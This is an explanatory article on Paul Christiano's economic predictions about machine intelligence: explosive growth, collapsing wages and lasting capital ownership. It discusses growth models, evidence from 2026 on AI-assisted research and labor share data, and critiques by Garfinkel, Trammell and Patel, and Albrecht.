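# Paul Christiano on the economics of machine intelligence and explosive growth

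## Christiano's three predictions and the growth arithmetic behind them

Paul Christiano is a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. In blog posts from 2014 on, he worked through how the economy would change with "machine intelligence", his term for AI that can do everything a human worker can do, as well as a human does it. He expected growth to speed up at least tenfold and wages to fall very low, and he thought human wishes might no longer be the only thing shaping the future.

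Christiano came to the subject from computer science rather than economics. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Paul Christiano* (2015), published a year after the first posts, lists him as a doctoral student in the theory of computing at Berkeley. According to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast on AI risk, he finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017, then ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, and later joined the Alignment Research Center. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel credits him with leading OpenAI's invention of training from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers shape what the model learns.

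Christiano made the argument in four posts. He published *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* on his blog Rational Altruist on May 14, 2014. It deals with who would own the world's resources after machine intelligence arrives, and for how long. *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014), which contains the predictions, appeared on the same blog on August 23. The copy on effectivealtruism.org is dated August 23, 2013, which is a year too early, because the text mentions the video "Humans Need Not Apply", which came out in August 2014. Christiano published "Hyperbolic growth" in 2017 and *Takeoff speeds* (2018) on February 24, 2018, the latter on a newer blog, The Sideways View. *Takeoff speeds* applies the argument about growth to the question of how sudden the changes from powerful AI would be.

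### The three predictions

In August 2014 Christiano gave human-level AI "more than a 1-in-5 chance" of arriving in his lifetime. He gave no probabilities for the three impacts he predicted it would have if it arrived, but he ranked his confidence in them in words.

Christiano expected growth rates to rise "by at least an order of magnitude", and probably further, until the economy ran into severe shortages of resources. He said that the last 200 years brought more change than the 10,000 years before the common era, and that some future period of four years may bring more change than the last 200. Each period is one-fiftieth as long as the one before it, so he had in mind something much more extreme than the tenfold minimum. He also defined "much faster growth" as growth, "and especially intellectual progress", at ten times today's pace or more, but economic growth and intellectual progress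 are different quantities. If machines did a century's worth of science in a decade while factories and power plants expanded at the usual speed, that decade would fit the words about intellectual progress but fail a test on output.

Christiano called the fall in wages the most robust of the three predictions. Most people would probably not work, and those who did would mostly serve other people in roles where customers want a human. He hoped people would stay fairly rich in absolute terms, chiefly because some of them would own machines. The prediction is robust largely because it concerns wages by the time AI can do everything humans can do, not wages in the near future. Christiano described it in that form as less interesting.

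Christiano flagged the prediction about values as the most speculative of the three. He reasoned that people are currently almost the only force pushing the world toward chosen outcomes. Asteroids and continental drift also change the world, but not toward any goal. Machines that manage firms and make investments could become another goal-directed force, and their goals might be worthless to us. He thought this impact would probably be bad, whereas he expected the effects of fast growth and falling wages on human welfare to be large and good on balance. He also thought it was the easiest of the three for governments or researchers to prevent by coordinating, and the most important in the long run. The May post adds a reason for concern, which is that whoever or whatever holds resources at the transition may keep its share for a very long time. Christiano called that conclusion "plausible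 though very far from certain".

Christiano expected these changes to be gradual. Growth had been accelerating for millennia, and he expected wages to start falling, unevenly, long before everybody became unemployable. Firms can already hold resources and pursue goals in a way no single person could, and he expected this ability to increase continuously with automation. Gradual change became the main subject of the 2018 post.

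Christiano acknowledged that little of this was new. He pointed to the economist Robin Hanson, who had speculated about an economy of "emulations", or human minds copied onto computers, and he had picked up many of the supporting points from the researcher Carl Shulman. He said most of the ideas were much older. Hanson had also done some of the formal work. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists among its predecessors a 2001 paper in which Hanson put AI into a neoclassical growth model, the textbook kind that derives output from capital, labor and technology. Christiano wanted to organize the ideas, and he hoped people would discuss the three impacts separately. Someone can accept that wages will collapse and still doubt that growth will go up tenfold.

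### Growth rates, substitutes and shares

World output, or gross world product, is the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) estimates that it was $74 trillion in 2019 (in 1990 dollars), twice the 2000 figure. That is a doubling time of 19 years, or growth of about 3.7% a year.

Output that grows 3% a year doubles in about 23 years; at 30% it doubles in a little over two and a half. After ten years, the 3% economy is a third larger and the 30% economy is almost fourteen times as large. World output now grows at roughly 3% a year, so Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses 30% as the threshold for "explosive growth", the same tenfold increase in the growth rate that Christiano had named as his minimum.

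Growth is exponential when the percentage growth rate, and therefore the doubling time, stays constant. Roodman's example is a virus whose number of carriers doubles every week. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as the economy gets bigger, so each doubling takes less time than the last. People often call any fast growth "exponential", which hides the difference. An economy that moved up to 30% a year and stayed there would be growing both explosively and, in the strict sense, exponentially. Christiano's growth prediction therefore does not depend on hyperbolic growth, although one of his arguments draws on it.

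The effect of machines on wages depends on whether they are complements, which make workers' labor more valuable, or substitutes, which replace workers. The same technology can go from one to the other. Christiano's example is the horse, which complemented the carriage until engines replaced it completely. He expected something similar to happen to people. In the meantime, pay would fall for many kinds of workers and rise for those still needed alongside automation, a group that would shrink until nobody was left.

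The labor share is the fraction of output that people receive in exchange for work, as the economist Philip Trammell explains in the interview *Phil Trammell on economic growth under transformative AI*. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of assets such as buildings, machines and land. Christiano gives the example of someone who owns 1% of the world's capital but collects only about 0.3% of world product, because most output goes to wages. This implies a capital share of about 30% and a labor share of about 70%. If machines did all the work and the labor share dropped to zero, the same 1% of capital would bring in 1% of world product, more than three times the earlier share. Christiano's argument about lasting wealth depends on this increase.

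### The equation for hyperbolic growth

Hyperbolic growth has a compact formula. Write Y for world output. Then

dY/dt = aY^(1+B)

where dY/dt is the amount by which output increases per year, a is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate:

g = aY^B

If B is zero, the growth rate is a constant, a, and growth is exponential. If B is 1, doubling output doubles the growth rate. If B is 0.5, output has to quadruple before the growth rate doubles.

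The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this equation to world population in 1960 and made a point that helps explain B. If two populations each grow 2% a year and have no contact, their combined total also grows 2% a year, so size alone does not speed up growth. A larger population grows faster only if its members affect one another, for instance by copying each other's inventions. B above zero means that such effects outweigh crowding and competition for resources.

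Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, from figures for world output going back to 10,000 BCE. *Historical economic growth trends*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, finds that each doubling of the world economy multiplied the yearly increase in output by 2^1.5 to 2^1.75, or about 2.8 to 3.4. Exponential growth would have multiplied it by 2. The exponent in the equation is 1 + B, so this finding implies that B is between 0.5 and 0.75, a range that includes Roodman's estimate.

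Any positive B has an odd consequence, and a short derivation shows where it comes from. Since g = aY^B, a 1% rise in output raises the growth rate by B percent. Output is rising at the rate g, so the growth rate is itself rising at the rate B × g. It follows that the reciprocal, 1/g, falls by the fixed amount B every year. A quantity that falls by a fixed amount reaches zero on a definite date, and when 1/g is zero, g is infinite and so is output. If g0 is today's growth rate, the wait is

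1/(B × g0) years

Suppose the economy starts out growing 1% a year and B is 0.5. Then 1/g starts at 100 and falls by 0.5 each year, so it reaches zero after 200 years. AI Impacts gets the same figure. The table compares this path with an economy that keeps growing at 1%. Both start with an output of 1, and the growth rates are instantaneous.

| Years from the start | Output at a constant 1% | Output with B = 0.5 | Growth rate with B = 0.5 |
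|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.7 | 4 | 2% |
| 150 | 4.5 | 16 | 4% |
| 180 | 6.0 | 100 | 10% |
| 190 | 6.7 | 400 | 20% |
| 199 | 7.3 | 40,000 | 200% |

Somebody living in the hyperbolic economy would notice little for the first century. The first doubling takes 59 years, the second 41 and the third 29. Almost all of the growth comes in the last two decades. The date also depends heavily on the inputs. With B at 0.75, the wait falls from 200 years to 133, and with B at 0.5 but growth at today's 3%, it is 67 years.

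The infinity marks the point where the equation stops applying and is not a forecast, since no economy could follow the curve to its end. In the last year of the example, output would have to double infinitely many times, at intervals far too short to build anything. Robert Solow, whose growth models dominate the textbooks, joked of such results that it is one thing for a quantity to pass every limit eventually and quite another for it to pass "any stated bound before Christmas." Roodman attributes the infinity to the way calculus treats innovation, as an endless series of tiny steps that spread around the globe at infinite speed. Real inventions take time to spread, and that alone keeps output finite, though it could still become enormous. The equation also leaves out energy and natural resources.

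Von Foerster and his colleagues provided the best-known example of how such an extrapolation can fail. They extended their population curve to the date when it would become infinite, Friday, November 13, 2026, and called that date doomsday, evidently as a joke. Their curve had fitted two thousand years of data, but population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, only eight years after they published, and then fell by half.

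With B at 0.5, output has to rise a hundredfold for the growth rate to rise tenfold. Starting from 3% a year, growth would reach an explosive 30% after about 60 years, when the economy would be a hundred times its present size. If machine intelligence brought explosive growth much sooner than that, it would do so by raising a or B, and the historical curve does not show whether that would happen. Christiano doubted that extending the curve gave "particularly robust or even meaningful predictions", and concluded only that nobody should be surprised by a future with much faster growth.

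## Why automation would speed up growth, and what history shows

Christiano based his growth prediction mostly on two mechanisms and used the historical record as looser support. Machines could take over research, which would make each round of technical progress shorter than the last. They could also build more machines, which would let the economy grow faster than the human workforce.

### Machines that do research

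Christiano started from a deliberately crude story in which a year of human effort halves the cost of the hardware and software needed for some task. Once machines do this research themselves, the same budget buys twice as much of it, so the next halving would take six months and the one after that three. If this pattern continued, infinitely many halvings would fit into the second year. Christiano thought reality was very unlikely to be this simple, but he found the basic conclusion "quite plausible".

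The story requires that machines do all of the research, that twice as many machine researchers finish in half the time, and that each halving take no more work than the one before. The last premise looks the least realistic, but the argument can work without it. Suppose the work needed grows by a fixed factor with each halving, while the research budget stays the same. The rounds then last the following numbers of months.

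| Work needed, compared with the previous halving | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | All rounds together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 24 |
| 1.5 times | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 48 |
| 2 times | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | no limit |
| 3 times | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40.5 | no limit |

Every halving of cost doubles the research that the budget buys, so progress speeds up as long as the next halving takes less than twice as much research as the last. Christiano expected diminishing returns to become steep enough to prevent this speedup "very far past human level". He called this a fairly solid prediction but did not argue for it, saying that the case could fill a post of its own.

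Human research has been getting harder. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) bases its critique on a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years. The country therefore has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

Erdil and Besiroglu used the same work for the opposite purpose in their 2023 paper on explosive growth. They took from it a return on research of 0.32, meaning that doubling research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about 25%, a factor of 2^0.32. Doubling the number of machines would then raise output both directly and through the extra ideas. Growth accelerates if the two effects together more than double output. The extra ideas multiply output by 2^0.32, so the direct effect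 only has to multiply it by more than 2^0.68, or about 1.6.

The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that the figure of 0.32 would hold. It expects the return to drift toward zero as AI researchers become abundant, unless there is a major breakthrough. Similarly, Qatar's almost unlimited supply of guest workers makes each additional worker worth little. At a return of zero, doubling the machines would have to double output by itself just to give steady exponential growth. Both sides are extrapolating, because nobody has measured the return on research when researchers are nearly free.

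The supply of human-level AI systems could certainly grow fast. Shane Legg, Marcus Hutter and colleagues at Google DeepMind discuss this in a June 2026 paper, *From AGI to ASI*. In an example reported by the Chinese outlet 新智元, in *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), 1,000 copies of a human-level system increase tenfold every year and number 100 million after five years. A tenfold increase is a little over three doublings, which would take 43 years at Bloom's rate. Once the copies outnumbered human researchers, research effort would grow by that much each year.

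Tasks that stay slow are a more difficult problem for the 12-6-3 sequence. If thinking and programming take up half of a research project and waiting for experiments takes up the other half, infinitely fast thinking only doubles the project's speed. For a tenfold speed-up, machines must eliminate nine-tenths of the time. The economist Charles Jones, whom the foundation quotes, wrote that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Christiano's definition of machine intelligence rules out tasks that only people can do, but drug trials and the construction of chip factories would still take time. Christiano conceded that the story breaks down once "cheap" and "fast" diverge. Slow tasks rule out an infinite rate of progress, but they are a much weaker objection to a tenfold increase, because machines can redesign many of them or run them side by side.

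### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Christiano anticipated the objection that technology already helps people develop technology, so the acceleration should be visible by now. He answered in 2014 that growth had accelerated for millennia, with a pause of only 50 to 75 years. By late 2026 there was more direct evidence, since AI systems were doing part of the research on their successors.

Some of the evidence concerns individual workers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described new data in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggesting that recent models speed up software developers, whereas models from early 2025 had slowed experienced developers down. In July, METR (2026) cited two self-reported estimates of the productivity gain among researchers, about twofold from its own work and about fourfold from Anthropic's documentation for its model Mythos Preview.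 Both came with strong warnings about how to interpret them. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, reported that models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research requires and that those skills are becoming harder to measure.

Making workers faster does not necessarily speed up progress. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a safety and security report on a new model, that its own progress had not sped up significantly.

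A few weeks later, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two statements can both be true. If each advance takes more work than the last, AI could be doing a large part of that work while the pace stays the same.

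OpenAI's figures look more dramatic. In November the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts, here on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

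Part of that jump may reflect a backlog of research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model that appeared around March 2026 then used two years of research at once. On this account, ordinary human work and unused computing power could produce the same kink. Pretraining loss is also a partial measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which gives Anthropic's own loss curve, notes that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

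Broader measures also show a speed-up, but the cause is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three out of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), an ongoing LessWrong thread, looked at each company separately. It found that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, before AI agents were good enough to explain the change, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic might simply have sped up because it adopted the training method OpenAI was already using.

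Christiano's mechanism requires one speed-up to lead to another. A single doubling in speed at each company is consistent with that, but one good invention would also produce it. The pretraining data after February 2026 cover too short a period to show whether one speed-up is leading to another.

### Machines that build machines

The other mechanism works even if nobody invents anything. Today an economy with fixed technology can grow only about as fast as its workforce, because there are soon too few people to operate additional machines. If machines replace the workers, that limit disappears, and the economy could then grow as fast as robots can make more robots. Christiano thought this rate was much higher than that of human population growth, but he gave no figure.

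How much higher depends on a short calculation. Economists call an economy in which output is proportional to capital an AK model, and its growth rate is

g = s × v − d

where s is the share of output that people reinvest, v is the yearly output per dollar of machines, and d is the share of machines that wears out each year. Suppose a dollar of machines yields 30 cents of output a year, people reinvest half of it, and 5% of the machines wear out. The economy grows 10% a year. To reach 30% at the same rate of saving, a dollar of machines would have to yield 70 cents. Robots that copy themselves therefore guarantee faster growth than a stagnant population allows, but a tenfold increase also requires them to be cheap or productive.

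The Foundation for American Innovation objects that the AK model depends on doubling the machines exactly doubling output. If output rises by slightly less, growth eventually fades, and if it rises by slightly more, output becomes infinite in a finite time. The foundation also argues that people remain the final consumers. If owners spent all their income on more machines, production would outrun demand and profits would collapse, which would limit how long an economy could expand for the sake of expanding. This limit matters less while people still want things they cannot afford, or while owners have large projects of their own.

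In a later comment, Christiano showed how the two mechanisms combine. Let f be the size of the physical economy and f′ the amount by which it grows each year. With enough free energy and no new technology, machines copying machines gives

f′ = f

which is exponential growth. If a larger civilization also develops better technology, each machine produces more as f rises, and the equation becomes

f′ = f^(1+α)

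Here α depends on how quickly the returns to technology diminish, and it corresponds to B in the equation for hyperbolic growth. If every doubling of the economy makes machines 41% more productive, α is 0.5. Christiano added that good enough returns to technology would produce a similar equation even if the physical economy did not grow.

Roodman illustrates the same feedback with numbers. His example starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Reinvestment doubles all four in a generation, and output rises fourfold because better technology multiplies the yield of the other three. Four times the output pays for four times the investment, so each stock then grows from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36.

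Limited physical resources will eventually end any such growth. Cold Takes' *This Can't Go On* cites a calculation that energy use growing 2.3% a year would match the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years. At 30% a year, the same increase would take less than 220 years. Christiano's prediction allows for this limit, and he noted that robots depend less than people do on the living environment. Shortages could still arrive early. When Roodman added to his model natural resources that the economy uses up faster than sunlight restores them, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He hoped this was unrealistic, because people can respond to scarcity, for instance by switching to cleaner energy.

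People could also decide to prevent fast growth. Christiano thought this very unlikely because it would take unprecedented coordination and impose large losses on people alive at the time. He noted that governments struggle to cooperate even on environmental problems, where the harm is clearer and the cost of preventing it is smaller. The proposals of late 2026 are much more modest. Kaplan describes a suggestion by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that AI companies adopt common limits and cross each one only after they have become good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. That would slow the research mechanism for a while, whereas Christiano was considering a decision to give up fast growth for good.

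### Ten thousand years of acceleration

Christiano estimated that the economy took more than 1,500 years to double around 10,000 years ago, about 150 years in the 17th century and about 15 years in the 20th. He also calculated that the growth rate had doubled, on average, with every one and a half doublings of output. That implies a B of about 0.67, within the range of 0.5 to 0.75 implied by the AI Impacts fit. Christiano and AI Impacts both used the estimates of the economic historian Bradford DeLong, so their results don't independently confirm each other.

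The trend pointed to roughly the same date for a long time. According to AI Impacts, if you extrapolate from the years 0 to 500, the trend reaches infinity between 1700 and 2000. Data from 500 to 1000 put that date around 2100, and data from 1300 to 1950 put it in the late 20th century.

Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than Roodman's model predicts. The model, with its B of about 0.55, has a median date for the explosion of 2047, give or take 16 years. On that path, output would have been growing about 6.5% a year in 2019, but the actual rate was about 3.7%. Around the Industrial Revolution, the model instead underestimates growth. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the histories the model simulates from data up to 1700, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also high compared with the model's predictions.

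The blogger Scott Alexander drew on a conversation with Christiano to offer an explanation for the slowdown. For most of history, better technology produced more food, which supported more people, who came up with more inventions. This loop broke around 1960, because richer families began having fewer children. Machines made up for some of the missing workers, but they could not invent anything. AI could restore the loop by letting people spend money on AI systems that do the work of researchers.

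This explanation makes the slowdown much less damaging to Christiano's case, because machine intelligence would remove the cause. It also makes the old trend less useful as a forecast, because the trend would resume only if AI can do research. Davidson relies on the same loop in his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, and he concedes that income per person in the richest countries has grown about 2% a year since 1900 with no sign of speeding up. AI Impacts was unsure whether the historical acceleration came from the size of the economy or the size of the population. Part of the slowdown could also be due to research getting harder, which AI would then have to overcome too.

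### Garfinkel's critique and Christiano's reply

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel questioned whether the long acceleration had happened at all. He examined the data behind the claim that growth had risen in proportion to the size of the economy since the beginning of farming, and found that much of the data was guesswork. The economist Michael Kremer had made the claim famous in 1993, and as far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

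Even if the historical population figures are accurate, they do little to show that growth was hyperbolic. Garfinkel fitted an equation to population data up to 1700 in which the growth rate could rise with population. His estimates of the exponent, which corresponds to B, ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean plain exponential growth. Archaeological data were weak evidence against the hyperbolic pattern. Growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel thought this might have been a one-off change. Farming societies relied on muscle and plants for energy, had few educated people and did almost no organized research, and industrial societies differed on all of these points.

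In response, Christiano gave up a substantial piece of evidence. He had taken it as established that growth was faster from AD 1 to 1500 than in the preceding 10,000 years. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the earlier 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times, which is far too much. But if the estimate for AD 1 is off by half and population only doubled by 1500, the same rate would have multiplied it about 100 times over the earlier period, which is quite believable. Christiano accepted that errors of this size were likely and that the data could not show an acceleration within the farming era.

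The main alternative to a single accelerating curve, which goes back to Robin Hanson, describes history as three exponentials, one each for foraging, farming and industry. Christiano did not accept that this explained history better. He argued that it has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit the data better even if it is wrong, and any particular version of it starts out less probable. He also said that it fits the years after 1500, which have the best data, terribly. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries need not look like a sum of exponentials, that new crops from the Americas had pushed up population at the start of that period, and that even the modern figures were shaky. He came to regard the two readings as about equally plausible.

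The choice between them matters less for the forecast than the long dispute suggests. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* argues that a history of separate growth eras also points to a dramatic acceleration this century, because a new era could begin. Garfinkel prefers a messier account, in which growth in each era stays below some rough ceiling. His account does not predict when the next change will come.

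In an earlier short post, Christiano wrote that "the smart money is on acceleration eventually continuing". He told Garfinkel that he still considered this the single most likely outcome, but that he concluded only "maybe, maybe not" from history about a coming takeoff. He thought even this undercut the common assumption that the future will resemble the recent past. He said he looked at what was happening in technology for anything more definite.

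## Falling wages, capital ownership and lasting influence

If machines do the research and build the factories, people's incomes will depend on what human work is still worth and on who owns the machines. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson traces the idea behind Christiano's prediction about wages to the economist David Ricardo in 1821. He adds that since then machines seem mostly to have raised the demand for workers. Anyone who predicts a collapse in wages has to explain why machines would stop doing so.

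### From helping workers to replacing them

Hanson's explanation is a formal model of an economy with many kinds of jobs. Each job complements all the others, so a computer that keeps good accounts makes drivers and salespeople more valuable. Within a single job, computers replace people. While computers are expensive, they do only the few jobs where they have the biggest advantage, and wages rise with the economy. As computers get cheaper, they take over more jobs, until they do most of them and human labor hardly matters to output.

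From then on, nobody will pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work, so wages will fall about as fast as the price of computers. Hanson assumed this price halves every two years. At that rate, wages would fall 97% in ten years, while output would grow 45% a year instead of 4.3%. Wages could fall below what a person needs to live on if machines cost less than that to run.

The changeover could also be quick. Hanson calculated that computers could go from doing a quarter of all job types to three-quarters in four years. This assumes that output per person grows 22% a year during that time, and that people's advantage over computers is three times as large in a fairly hard job (the 75th percentile) as in a fairly easy one (the 25th).

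Christiano's example of the horse and carriage follows the same pattern, and Hanson cites a 1985 version of it. But people, unlike horses, can own the machines that replace them, and Christiano made this the condition for a good outcome. He expected people to keep paying each other for work in "distinctively human roles", but when a barber pays a singer who pays a teacher, money only moves around among people. Most new goods and ideas would come from machines, and people would receive them mainly because they owned some of the machines. In Hanson's model, too, people's incomes can rise rapidly while their wages collapse, provided that people as a group keep a fixed fraction of all capital.

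Christiano mentioned human roles only in passing, but in Hanson's model they determine whether wages collapse. Hanson worked through a case in which labor's share of output falls from 25% to 5% and stays there because buyers insist on a human for some services. Wages then rise with the economy, which doubles every 27 months. Even if the share dropped overnight and cut wages by four-fifths, they would return to their old level in about five and a half years. Labor would keep its 5% only if owners went on spending the same fraction of a fast-growing income on human company and performance, and any owners who were machines might not want those things.

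Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, reached similar conclusions with a model that ranks tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. If human tasks have a maximum difficulty, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save. Wages can rise forever if there are always enough harder tasks. Society could also keep wages growing by reserving enough "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, for people.

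Korinek and Suh also found that wages can fall well before full automation, when machines take over tasks faster than the economy builds up capital. In one simulation, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but they recover once capital catches up. A fall in wages would therefore be weak evidence that full automation was close.

### Jobs and the labor share in 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the US labor share at 52.8% for the second quarter in *Labor share at its lowest level* (2026). The share had stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), a report on a speech by Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr. The decline therefore began long before companies had AI that could do office work. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that a different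 measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, fell to 49.6% in the third quarter.

Payroll data give more direct evidence of AI's effect on employment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no evidence of widespread job losses, but employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. SIEPR, a policy research institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the US and the UK.

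This uneven pattern is roughly what Christiano expected from partial automation. Hanson's model also allows wages to rise for a long time before they fall, so a healthy job market in 2026 isn't evidence against the prediction. Neither set of figures can test a claim about what happens once machines can do everything.

### The naive model of capital accumulation

The distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has had little predictable effect on the world today. Christiano thought machine intelligence might change that by making shares of wealth last. He wrote that he was trying to understand what was likely to happen and was "not making any normative claims" about what should happen. He didn't keep to this entirely, since he also called wages below subsistence "desirable if properly managed".

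Christiano started with what he called a naive model, in which whoever controls a share of today's resources controls the same share of what they produce. If everyone reinvested everything, the economy would grow but nobody's share would change. Owners who spend part of their income fall behind those who reinvest all of it. Suppose two people start equally rich and earn 10% a year, and one reinvests all of it while the other spends half. After 50 years, the one who reinvests everything has 91% of their combined wealth, and after a century 99%.

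Christiano tracked the share of resources controlled by each value, rather than by each person. A value, such as a moral philosophy or one person's self-interest, "controls" resources when someone uses them to serve it. The model can therefore cover owners who change their minds and owners who are not human.

The model describes today's world badly, and Christiano thought the main reason was that the most important resources are people. You can't own the next generation, however much of the world you own now. He gave four examples of how this makes the model inaccurate, and argued that machine intelligence could reverse each of them.

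Heirs have their own values, so if 1% of people share your outlook today, parents and teachers can't guarantee that 1% of the next generation will share it. But owners of machines could "probably, eventually" choose what values new machines have.

Most income goes to wages, so someone who owns 1% of the world's capital collects only about 0.3% of world output. If machines did all the work, that owner would collect the full 1%.

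Governments tax or confiscate large fortunes, but Christiano suggested that machines might win political representation if they could argue as persuasively as people and appear as sympathetic. If 1% of these machines shared your values, that 1% would have political influence to match its wealth, and there would be no particular reason to expect governments to redistribute that wealth to others.

When owners die, the managers they leave in charge never have quite the same values. A machine could share their values exactly, and once technology had stabilized, the same machine or copies of it could stay in charge indefinitely.

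The effect of wages is the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose everyone invests their whole income, and one person starts with 1% of the world's capital. The table shows that person's share of the world's capital after the capital stock has grown, for different values of capital's share of income.

| Capital's share of income | After capital doubles | After it grows tenfold | After it grows a hundredfold |
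|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (roughly today) | 0.62% | 0.20% | 0.04% |
| 70% | 0.81% | 0.50% | 0.25% |
| 95% | 0.97% | 0.89% | 0.79% |
| 100% (machines do all the work) | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Real workers spend most of their wages, so old fortunes shrink more slowly than the top row implies. The table also shows that wealth can last even if wages don't disappear. If human-only jobs still provided 5% of income, the owner would still have four-fifths of the original share after a hundredfold expansion.

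Christiano considered the objection that owners also lose wealth through bad luck. If nobody gains what they lose, the economy grows more slowly. For example, if it would otherwise grow 2% a year but accidents destroy 1% of everything, it grows 1%. If someone else gains what they lose, then looking for such windfalls is itself profitable, and an owner of 1% of everything would own 1% of the machines that do it.

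Christiano was far from sure of the conclusion. Its most doubtful assumptions are that owners continue to save, that voters and governments leave them alone, and that machines keep the values they were given.

### Would the rich keep their share?

Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, give a similar account of wealth after full automation, without mentioning Christiano. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because when there are more hammers than hands to use them, an extra hammer earns little and workers become more valuable. This limits how much accumulating capital increases inequality, but the limit disappears once robots can do the workers' jobs.

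Their figures show a weakness in Christiano's condition for a good outcome. People as a group could own all the machines while most individuals owned none. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no shares in 2022. Real estate makes up about half the wealth held by the poorer half of the country, and inexpensive houses are not much use to an automated economy.

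Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. The US coefficient for income before redistribution is 0.42, and the highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They suggest that full automation might produce a coefficient of around 0.95 even if everyone saved the same fraction, paid the same tax rate and earned the same return. Differences in saving and returns could push it higher.

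Like Christiano, they expect patient owners to end up the wealthiest. An heir who squandered a fortune could never earn it back by working, so families would have a strong reason to tie up their money in trusts. Charitable foundations could grow too. American law generally makes them spend 5% of their assets a year, but this would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) objected that Trammell and Patel had jumped to an extreme case. He saw two ways for labor's share to reach zero. Machines could become perfect substitutes for people, leaving nothing at which people had even a relative advantage. Or capital could grow without limit, which would require its return to stay high enough forever to make further saving worthwhile.

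That condition could be hard to meet. Albrecht assumed that savers want a return of about 3% a year for waiting. Rapid progress also makes machines obsolete, and he thought AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year. Each additional machine would then have to yield more than 33% a year, no matter how many already existed. If the yield ever dropped below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps with capital receiving 70% or 80% of income.

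Albrecht's argument weakens Christiano's case less than Trammell and Patel's, because Christiano's definition of machine intelligence already comes close to the perfect substitution that Albrecht mostly set aside. Applied to Christiano's case, Albrecht's doubts are about whether and when such machines will exist. Even if the capital share stopped at 70%, large fortunes would shrink far more slowly than under today's division of income.

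Trammell and Patel want a global tax on capital that rises with wealth, and they accept that it would slow growth. Albrecht replied that such a tax would hurt workers for as long as they still matter. Savers who can't get the return they want would save less, so firms would have fewer machines and wages would fall. He noted that governments could tax consumption or land instead.

Even a well-designed tax needs governments that can enforce it. Trammell and Patel point out that owners of capital can escape a tax by making new investments abroad, and that high returns speed this up. If returns are 5% a year, a low-tax country that starts with as much capital as a high-tax one takes around a decade to have twice as much. At 100%, it takes no more than a year.

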